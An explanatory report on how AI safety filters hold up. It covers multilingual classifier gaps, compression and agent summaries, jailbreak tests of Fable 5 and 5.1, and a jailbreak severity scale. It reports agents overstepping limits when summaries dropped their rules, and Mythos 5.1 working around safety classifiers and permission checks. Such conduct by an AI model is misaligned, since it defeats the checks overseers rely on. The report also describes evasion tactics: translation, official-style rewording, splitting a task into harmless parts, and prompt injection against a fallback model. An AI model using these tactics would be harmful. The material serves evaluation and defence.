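Classifiers that learn mostly from English can fail badly in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper introducing a filtering platform, compares several on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted. The classifier WildGuard scored 93.9 out of 100 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. These are F1 scores, which combine precision *p* (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate *d*:

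F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*)

On a set of toxic prompts, WildGuard caught about 89% in English and 9% in Arabic, assuming all its flags were correct, which is plausible for such a set.

Classifiers trained on many languages did much better in the same comparison. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. A version of Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic, but only 75.3 in Indonesian. *SEALGuard* (2025) used 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and also found that existing classifiers were less effective outside English.

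Rarer languages cause larger drops, even for recent classifiers. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used questions by professionals in six African countries to generate conversations in which an assistant either follows or breaks a set of rules. It then used Google Translate to put the conversations and rules into African languages, which gave 2,307 test items in ten languages after quality checks. The classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which receives the rules along with the conversation, had an F1 score of 97.3 when both were in English. Its score fell to 84.9 when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78.3 when the rules were too. The larger 120B version fell from 95.1 to 81.5 and then 52.0, so a bigger classifier isn't always more robust.

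F1 doesn't show whether a classifier missed more violations or raised more false alarms. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, report the two separately. They derived rules from AI regulations in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish, and had models write plain requests that either broke or respected each rule. They then rewrote the requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The test set has about 20,000 items, including model responses. The results for some of the classifiers, averaged over languages, were:

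| Classifier | Plain requests: detected | Plain requests: false positives | Rewritten requests: detected | Rewritten requests: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues built BabelGuard and trained it on data from the same process as the test data, which gives it an advantage. They also gave BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each request, while the other three classifiers applied their own general categories. Some of the low detection rates therefore probably reflect different rules rather than trouble with the language. Rewriting a request in an official style, without changing its language, lowered detection by 14 to 46 percentage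 points for the four outside classifiers.

Results for the same classifier can also differ from paper to paper. On RTP-LX, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 score of 79 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard, while *SingGuard* (2026) reports 52 for it in its "loose" setting. This 27-point gap is bigger than many of the reported differences between languages, so small differences in these rankings mean little.

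False positive rates are also too high for these filters to be used to block people. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's comparison of its own classifiers with others, used 72,229 items in six widely used languages. The chip maker's larger classifier flagged 9.8% of harmless content, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for three public classifiers. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because test sets often include harmless text that resembles harmful text. But a developer can't assume they would fall to the small fractions of a per cent that a blocking filter needs.

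A low false positive rate can also hide poor performance. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of similar sentences, one hateful and one not. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than a native speaker. In Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, even the more capable systems were close to guessing. They point out that if a company publishes only false positives, a language its system handles badly can appear to be the most fairly treated, because a classifier that rarely flags anything in a language also rarely flags harmless text in it.

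### A test that changes only the user's language

Most of these tests use different prompts for different languages or rewrite the whole text. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's instruction, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They tested guards, which are classifiers that check each action an agent is about to take and block it if it looks unsafe. Their benchmark has 1,220 recorded steps from tasks such as banking and travel, 352 of them unsafe. In each step, they left everything except the instruction unchanged, including the agent's notes, the web pages it had read and the action itself.

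Translation had a modest effect on most of the 19 guards. Small guards tended to miss more unsafe steps and larger ones to block more harmless steps, and a developer that tested only in English would notice neither problem. Nemotron Nano 9B missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps when the instruction was in Amharic, a fall of 7.4 percentage points in detection. Every statistically clear fall in detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Among open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters, the worst was Nemotron 3.5 30B, which blocked 5 percentage points more harmless steps in Amharic.

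Some cases were far more extreme than these averages. Translating one instruction into Turkish made a guard block 92% of that task's steps instead of 12%. Translating the instruction had more effect than rewording it in English, and the extra changes tended to occur where the agent's own notes restated the request in English, which suggests that the guards were reacting to the mismatch between the two languages.

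The most capable models' verdicts hardly changed with translation, but this is limited evidence that they understand translated requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's instruction, so it must have based them on the rest of the record. The test therefore can't show how well it understands a request in Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were also stable, but the researchers tested it only on German, French and Turkish translations, not on the two rarer languages.

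### Are models' own refusals weaker outside English?

A model's own refusals don't always get weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations, each a commercial model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. Of these, 22 configurations, including all those of xAI's Grok models, gave unsafe answers more often in English than in the low-resource languages. A failure to understand those languages could explain the difference, but the researchers found signs of this in only 2.2% of Grok's replies.

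*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested up to 60 languages and found that a Llama model also failed most often in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which human annotators made the final judgments, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. These results concern refusal training and can't replace tests of a separate filter, but they are a reason not to assume that what worked on GPT-4 in 2023 works on every current model.

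### Why scarce training data matters

A classifier can lack data in a language either in its pretraining or among the labelled examples it is later trained on. If its pretraining included little Amharic, it may not interpret the request correctly. If it can interpret Amharic but all the labelled examples were in English, it has not been trained to separate permitted from prohibited requests in Amharic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) cites this lack of labelled examples as the reason some classifiers score well in English but badly in other languages.

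A fixed threshold can make this worse. Suppose the filter blocks any score above 0.8, and a prohibited request scores 0.9 in English but 0.7 in Swahili because the classifier is less certain. The filter then lets the Swahili version through, even if the classifier still scores it higher than every harmless Swahili request. A lower threshold for Swahili would help here, but not if the classifier can't distinguish prohibited requests from harmless ones, as with Arabic in the tests by Sabadin and colleagues.

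Adding labelled examples helps when a filter has too few of them. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a set of 386,661 examples in nine languages, and the classifier trained on it outperformed its English-only predecessor by 31%. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a classifier for Indian languages with an F1 score of 0.891 on English requests and an average of 0.879 across ten other languages. A classifier may not need examples in every language. The smaller classifier in *CREST* (2025) scored about as well on low-resource languages missing from its training as on the languages it was trained on.

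The developers of these systems reported the results themselves, and a classifier can look better than it is when its test and training data come from similar machine translations. Still, the results suggest that much of the language gap is fixable. Anthropic's published method for weapons classifiers already includes translating the training examples, so its filter on AI development may have been trained on translated examples too.

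### Does translating the input into English help?

A service can translate each request into English before filtering it, instead of training a filter on every language. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system in which one component identifies the language, another translates anything that isn't English, and a third classifies the result. If a message mixes several languages, the system translates it piece by piece.

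The UbuntuGuard results give a rough idea of how much translating requests into English could help, because Abdullahi and colleagues translated their conversations from English. A perfect translation back would raise gpt-oss-safeguard-20B's score from 84.9 to about 97.3. It would not help PolyGuard, which scored 60.5 on the African-language conversations and 58.3 on the English ones.

Translation is least reliable in the languages where filters depend on it most. Abdullahi and colleagues also tried Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, but dropped it because the translated conversations averaged less than 1 on a 100-point quality scale. They were translating from English into Tumbuka, while a filter would need to translate from Tumbuka into English, which may be easier. But if the main model handles Tumbuka better than the translator does, it could correctly interpret a request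 that reaches the filter as nonsense.

Direct evidence that translation restores detection is weak. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports detection rates above 96% for a system that translates its input, and credits much of this to the translation step. But it tested only English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, which are all widely spoken. Its error counts are also inconsistent. It reports 24,144 correct results out of 24,145, which implies one error, but also reports one missed prompt and seven false alarms, which makes eight. A convincing test would run the same filter on the same requests with and without translation, and include rare languages.

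A developer with access to the main model can instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, which may represent a sentence's meaning similarly in different languages. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) does this with a 70-billion-parameter model. The team translated 2,800 examples into 52 human languages and 20 ciphers, which made 73 languages with English, and trained the classifier on only half of them. Anthropic's probes also use the main model's internal activity, so they could have the same advantage in languages that model handles well.

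### What does prompt compression remove?

"Compression" can mean three things. A company may shorten a prompt to reduce computation, an agent may summarise its own history to keep working, or a user may shorten a request to hide its purpose.

To save computing, some compressors delete words that seem unimportant, so a filter that runs afterwards receives only the remaining words. Others use an encoder to turn the text into a short series of number lists called memory vectors, which a text filter can't read. A company can avoid both problems by running its filter on the original text before compressing it.

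The main model's own refusals are at risk even then. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, gave four small open-weight models 156 harmful prompts, first as ordinary text and then as compressed vectors:

| Model | Compressor | Refused as text | Refused when compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
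| LLaMA 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Nguyen and Lin either trained the two compressors' encoders or used existing ones. The encoders' training rewarded preserving a text's meaning, but not the patterns that trigger a refusal. In two of the models, harmful prompts normally produced strong internal activity linked to refusal, but not after compression. The table may overstate the danger, because a model judged only whether each answer was a refusal. A confused or useless answer would count as a failure to refuse.

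They also tested a repair. For each training prompt, they compressed one copy as it was and another with a note saying that the request violated safety guidelines. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, Δ, that pushes the model towards refusing. They then changed each memory vector *m*ₖ to

*m*′ₖ = *m*ₖ + α *p*ₖ Δₖ

where *p*ₖ is a small classifier's estimate that the vector encodes something unsafe, and α sets the strength of the push. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, Mistral 7B v0.2 refused 57.5% as text and 16.5% when compressed. With α set to 2, it was back to 57.5%, and refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. Without the classifier, the models refused many more safe prompts.

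That small classifier is the closest example here of a filter on compressed input. Nguyen and Lin measured how it affected refusals, not how many prohibited prompts it caught, but the vectors evidently contained enough information for it to treat safe and harmful prompts differently. A company that must filter after compression could therefore train a classifier on the compressed form. Claude's customers submit text, so Anthropic can filter before any compression. The problem is more likely to arise in products that compress uploaded documents before running a safety check.

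### Summaries that agents write of their own work

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a coding agent that runs for hours produces more than that. When Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and similar programs get close to the limit, they replace the text so far with a model-written summary and continue from that (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). This is called compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many systems do it well before they reach the limit.

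Summaries lose details that can matter to a filter. *KVMem* (2026) puts the problem formally. If *C* is the summariser, there can be two different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ with

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂).

Suppose a student and an engineer at a large laboratory each spend an afternoon speeding up a slow kernel. Only the engineer's history includes a configuration file for several thousand accelerators. If both histories are compressed into summaries, each summary might say only that the kernel is now 20% faster and memory use is the next problem. A filter that reads only the summary would have to treat the two sessions alike.

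Tests of what agents remember show that such losses are common. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tracked the safety rules in agents' instructions as Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised them repeatedly. Although the model was told to keep these rules, 53% remained after the first summary and 10% after the fifth. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their limits in 87% of cases when the summary left those limits out, and never when it included them. If summaries drop rules the model was told to keep, they may well drop the size of a cluster, which it was not told to keep.

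Neither paper tested a filter on summarised conversations. The nearest result is from Pramod and colleagues, who found that a monitor caught more harmful conversations when it read the full history than when it read only the latest message. A monitor that read a summary would presumably perform somewhere in between, though a summary might also make a project easier to recognise by stating the goal of forty scattered requests in one sentence, such as "build the data pipeline for a new base model". That sentence would then accompany every later request, so one phrase that wrongly triggers the filter could get a harmless project blocked repeatedly.

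The company running the filter usually has one good chance to check the whole conversation, when the program sends it to a model to be summarized. The company can't do this if the program uses another company's model to write the summary. It can also keep a record of suspicious signs outside the conversation, where a summary can't erase them.

### Shortening a request to hide its purpose

Shortening a request doesn't necessarily make it harder to detect. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. In the BabelSafe tests, most classifiers caught plain requests far more often than longer ones with a professional-sounding context. If the subject is prohibited, cutting the surrounding text may make it more obvious.

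Leaving out context can be more effective when a request concerns AI development, because the context may be the only evidence of the work's scale. A private shorthand is as difficult for a filter as a rare language, and in both cases the developer can add examples to the filter's training.

### Do these results apply to AI development?

The *BabelSafe* rules include some legal obligations on AI developers, but the benchmark doesn't test requests for help with building a rival's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that developers have put the most effort into safeguards for biological weapons and hacking, so if those are weak, safeguards in other areas are probably weak too. Good results carry over less well, since a biology filter that works well in Swahili is little evidence that a newer filter on different content will.

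Translation may matter less for requests about AI development. An engineer asking about a kernel can translate the question, but the forty lines of code that come with it stay the same, and programmers in many countries use English terms such as "GPU" anyway. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, most of the text also stayed the same, and translation changed detection by at most a few percentage points for most guards. A question with no code, such as how to plan a pretraining run, is closer to the ordinary prompts on which translation weakened some classifiers much more.

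Outsiders could use fairly few requests to measure how a filter's catch rate differs between languages. If the filter catches 90% of prohibited requests in English and 80% in Swahili, about 200 requests in each language would usually be enough to detect the difference. The testers would have to choose the requests before seeing which ones the filter flags in English, since choosing them afterward would inflate the English catch rate. They would also have to check that the model's answers were equally useful in both languages.

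## How well do deployed filters withstand jailbreak attempts?

Someone determined to beat a filter can go beyond one translated or shortened prompt and keep trying new wordings, perhaps thousands if a program does it for them. AI companies and governments test filters against such persistence by having experts attack them, offering rewards to outsiders who get past them, or setting another model to attack them automatically. Nearly all the detailed results for Anthropic's newest models concern cybersecurity, and none covers the filter on frontier LLM development.

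### What counts as a successful jailbreak?

In its tests of Fable 5, Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one prohibited task, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all prohibited tasks in a field. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for each step.

Xander Davies leads a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, he compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model. The harmful projects he has in mind take many exchanges, so a single toxic reply wouldn't help an attacker much.

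A failed attack is also evidence that a filter works only if the model could have done the task without the filter. Anthropic therefore chose hacking tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker couldn't get Fable 5 to do one of them, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

### Results before Fable 5

Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers on attacks they had held out of the training data. Claude refused more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

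The team had prepared those attacks in advance, so no attacker could learn from a refusal and adjust. Testers who could adjust their attacks spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype was too strict for ordinary use. Later testers got past a less restrictive system of the same design.

In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Davies gave similar figures, with the time for some models rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though his team still got past every system it tested.

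Davies also found large differences between subjects. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can have a strong filter for one subject and weak protection for another. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

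Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

### Attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity filter

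Anthropic didn't claim that Fable 5's classifiers were unbreakable. It expected them to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it published results from several groups before or at launch. Some groups attacked Fable 5 itself, while others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards:

| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable way to complete them |
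| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | A working attack on the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
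| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

AISI got its first answers within hours, while the public bounty produced only two successes in about 1,000 hours. Differences in access probably explain part of the gap. Bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, whereas AISI used manual and automated methods. Cybersecurity experts also probed the safeguards. Bounty participants averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of their 100,000 attempts must have been quick.

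AISI called its findings interim and warned against comparing the time it spent on this test with the time it spent on tests of other models. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks for agents, and it was still working on a stronger attack when Anthropic released the model. Its result therefore doesn't measure how many days the filter can last.

Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none of them got Fable 5 to help. AISI got answers to single questions with a jailbreak of its own. The filter evidently stopped known attacks much better than new ones.

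An independent study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested both models with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A developer that tests only a fixed list of old jailbreaks will therefore overestimate how well its filter works.

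In Anthropic's internal test, the attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It gets up to 400 turns to make the target model complete a hacking task, and can go back and try something else after a block. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. According to SC Media, Anthropic cautioned that these tasks are mostly simple and "not representative of real cyber usage", and said it hadn't yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

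The filter can also act late. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions on this test, but only after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to avoid the filter. An agent can do useful work in 27 turns, so flagging nearly every session doesn't show that the filter stopped all the help.

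In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, which is a lower limit because neither model was jailbroken in the tests. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken for far less. Spending $14,000 would be a serious obstacle for a lone hobbyist, but a small expense for a company training a frontier model.

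### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

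The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass hadn't exposed any hacking ability unique to its most powerful models. In its view, the bypass had only let through requests that were probably harmless, which the filter blocks as a safety margin.

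This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report weren't especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the method that produced them, because someone who gets easy answers with a method might get harder ones with more work. Anthropic says it reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon, but its post doesn't describe any attempt to extend the technique to more harmful tasks.

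Outside opinion was divided. The Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release publicly without its safeguards, so the government had an understandable reason to intervene if users could easily get past them. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the US response outsized, but acknowledged knowing little about the specifics.

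The disagreement was partly about what counts as a bypass. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that users got around the restriction on cyberattacks within days. When a security researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak that month, Anthropic replied that the demonstration hadn't bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. A model can give an answer that looks alarming either because its filter failed or because the developer never meant to block that answer.

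Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it can't show how well the classifier would block new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which also take up much of an AI researcher's day.

Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of their findings. The Center for AI Safety notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

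The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks.

Two months later, Anthropic relaxed the rule itself. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It is not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers that more typical of attackers. Some of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 may therefore no longer count as a jailbreak.

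### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a way to help companies and governments discuss these risks.

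The scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
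- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It can raise the level if, for instance, the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse when combined with another one.

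Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it just before then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

So a jailbreak's rating can fall because other companies' models have improved, even if the filter is just as weak as before. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but the rating is a poor measure of the filter's strength, since a universal jailbreak could score zero if testers had used it only on easy tasks. The company that made the filter would also often do the rating, although Anthropic wants the scale to become a shared standard.

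In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This does not rule out a jailbreak rated high.

### Tests of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and couldn't get a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged one to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers didn't reveal their overall aim and got answers that were each acceptable under Anthropic's rules. When a request stated the aim, the filter blocked it.

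Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded by using a less capable model for the critical step of turning the material into a weapon. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results on their own, but it doesn't report testing this. Such a test would show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information for only two of them, both dual-use. In Anthropic's own test with an adaptive attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

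Falling back to an older model can create a weakness. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent acts against its user. Gray Swan's strongest automated attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding environments when Anthropic had switched off its separate defence against prompt injection. The cybersecurity filter had sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. The attacks succeeded only on those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

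The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the filter may have sent it the most dangerous requests and left Fable 5.1 with the easy ones. The success rate fell to 13% when the separate defence was switched on. Still, a developer that sends flagged requests to an older model also has to protect that model, including when the flag was a mistake.

Models sometimes get around safeguards without a user asking them to. Anthropic monitored its internal use and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a task.

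### Has anyone tested the filter on AI development?

Neither system card reports an attack on the "frontier_llm" filter, and Anthropic gives no testing hours, attempt counts or severity ratings for it. The robustness tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 used hacking tasks, and FAR.AI tested chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The bounty results run only to June 5, before Anthropic decided to make its safeguard on AI development visible.

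The visible filter on AI development would probably do worse than the cybersecurity results suggest. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, but it announced the AI development filter a day after launch. Davies's comparison of 5 hours with 10 minutes also shows that protection in one subject can be a poor guide to protection in another.

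The sessions in which Trajectory Labs got past Fable 5.1's filter with acceptable requests are the closest parallel to evading a filter on AI self-improvement. A hacking project made of harmless parts still needs a step that directs the attack at a target, and Fable 5.1 didn't provide that step. AI development often doesn't need one, since a faster kernel is already useful to a large laboratory.

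Testers would also need a different measure of success. An automated check can confirm that a hacking attack works, but a faster kernel doesn't show that the filter failed, because the fallback model might have written the same one. The first question on Anthropic's severity scale suggests a better measure: how much of the stronger model's extra ability did the attacker recover? If *M* is the unfiltered model's score on a prohibited task, *O* the fallback model's score and *A* the score that the attacker obtained, then

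recovered share = (*A* − *O*) / (*M* − *O*).

For example, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of about 70, and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 33. An attacker who used Fable 5 to reach a factor of 50 would have recovered 17/37, or 46%, of the difference. That task is probably too small for the filter to target, so a real test would need larger tasks. It would also need someone with access to Mythos 5 to measure *M*.

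For now, outsiders have little encouragement to look for weaknesses in this filter. Anthropic launched a programme in July for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it requests only those that concern cybersecurity.

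## Can filtering prompts slow AI self-improvement?

Even if Anthropic's filter on frontier development flagged every prohibited request and nobody could evade it, it would apply only to customers. Anthropic's own researchers use Claude to build its next version, and the best evidence that AI speeds up AI development comes from inside the company.

An outside engineer who asks for help with a kernel may get a weaker model, depending on the chip. Anthropic used Mythos for much the same kind of work. In a video for investors, partly transcribed by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown describes moving Claude onto AMD chips, which Anthropic hadn't used before. He says Mythos did it in three days with almost no human help, writing or adapting nearly all the kernels, while earlier moves to a new kind of chip had taken dozens of engineers months. The video is a sales pitch, but it describes the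 kind of help that the filter could keep a competitor from getting.

OpenAI's researchers don't depend on Claude either. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

### Should the leader restrict itself instead?

In a thread that Willison quotes, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI proposes that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He reasons that the frontier then wouldn't advance and no company would pull far ahead of the rest. He argues that Anthropic does the opposite by using its best model for its own research and restricting other people's use, so the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he thinks a company that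 says it wants to should follow his proposal.

His claim that the rule would stop the frontier "by definition" is too strong, because the leader could still make progress with its staff and its older models. A follower could also use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and shift the restriction to a new leader. The rule would probably hold back whoever was ahead and bring the others closer together. Someone would also have to check that the leader kept its promise.

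Howard's criticism of the existing policy does not depend on whether his alternative would work. A restriction on everyone except the leader can't directly slow the leader, and if it slows the others at all, it increases the lead.

Supporters can accept this and still argue that the filter reduces risk by slowing careless developers who are behind the frontier. If a careless company is a year behind a careful one, the filter may lengthen that gap, giving other people more time to fix vulnerable software and study the careful company's models.

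That reply assumes that the leader is more careful and uses its lead to take precautions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR was then partway through a study that found Anthropic's own pace had roughly doubled.

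### How much has AI sped up Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks inside the company. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and research methods. They concluded that on "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

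The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Other ways of estimating the speed-up give quite different answers, several of which appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
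| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

The staff estimates come from interviews and informal polls, and they doubled within a few months, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gives the polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

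Code output is a little more informative. Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that if each line was as valuable as before, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

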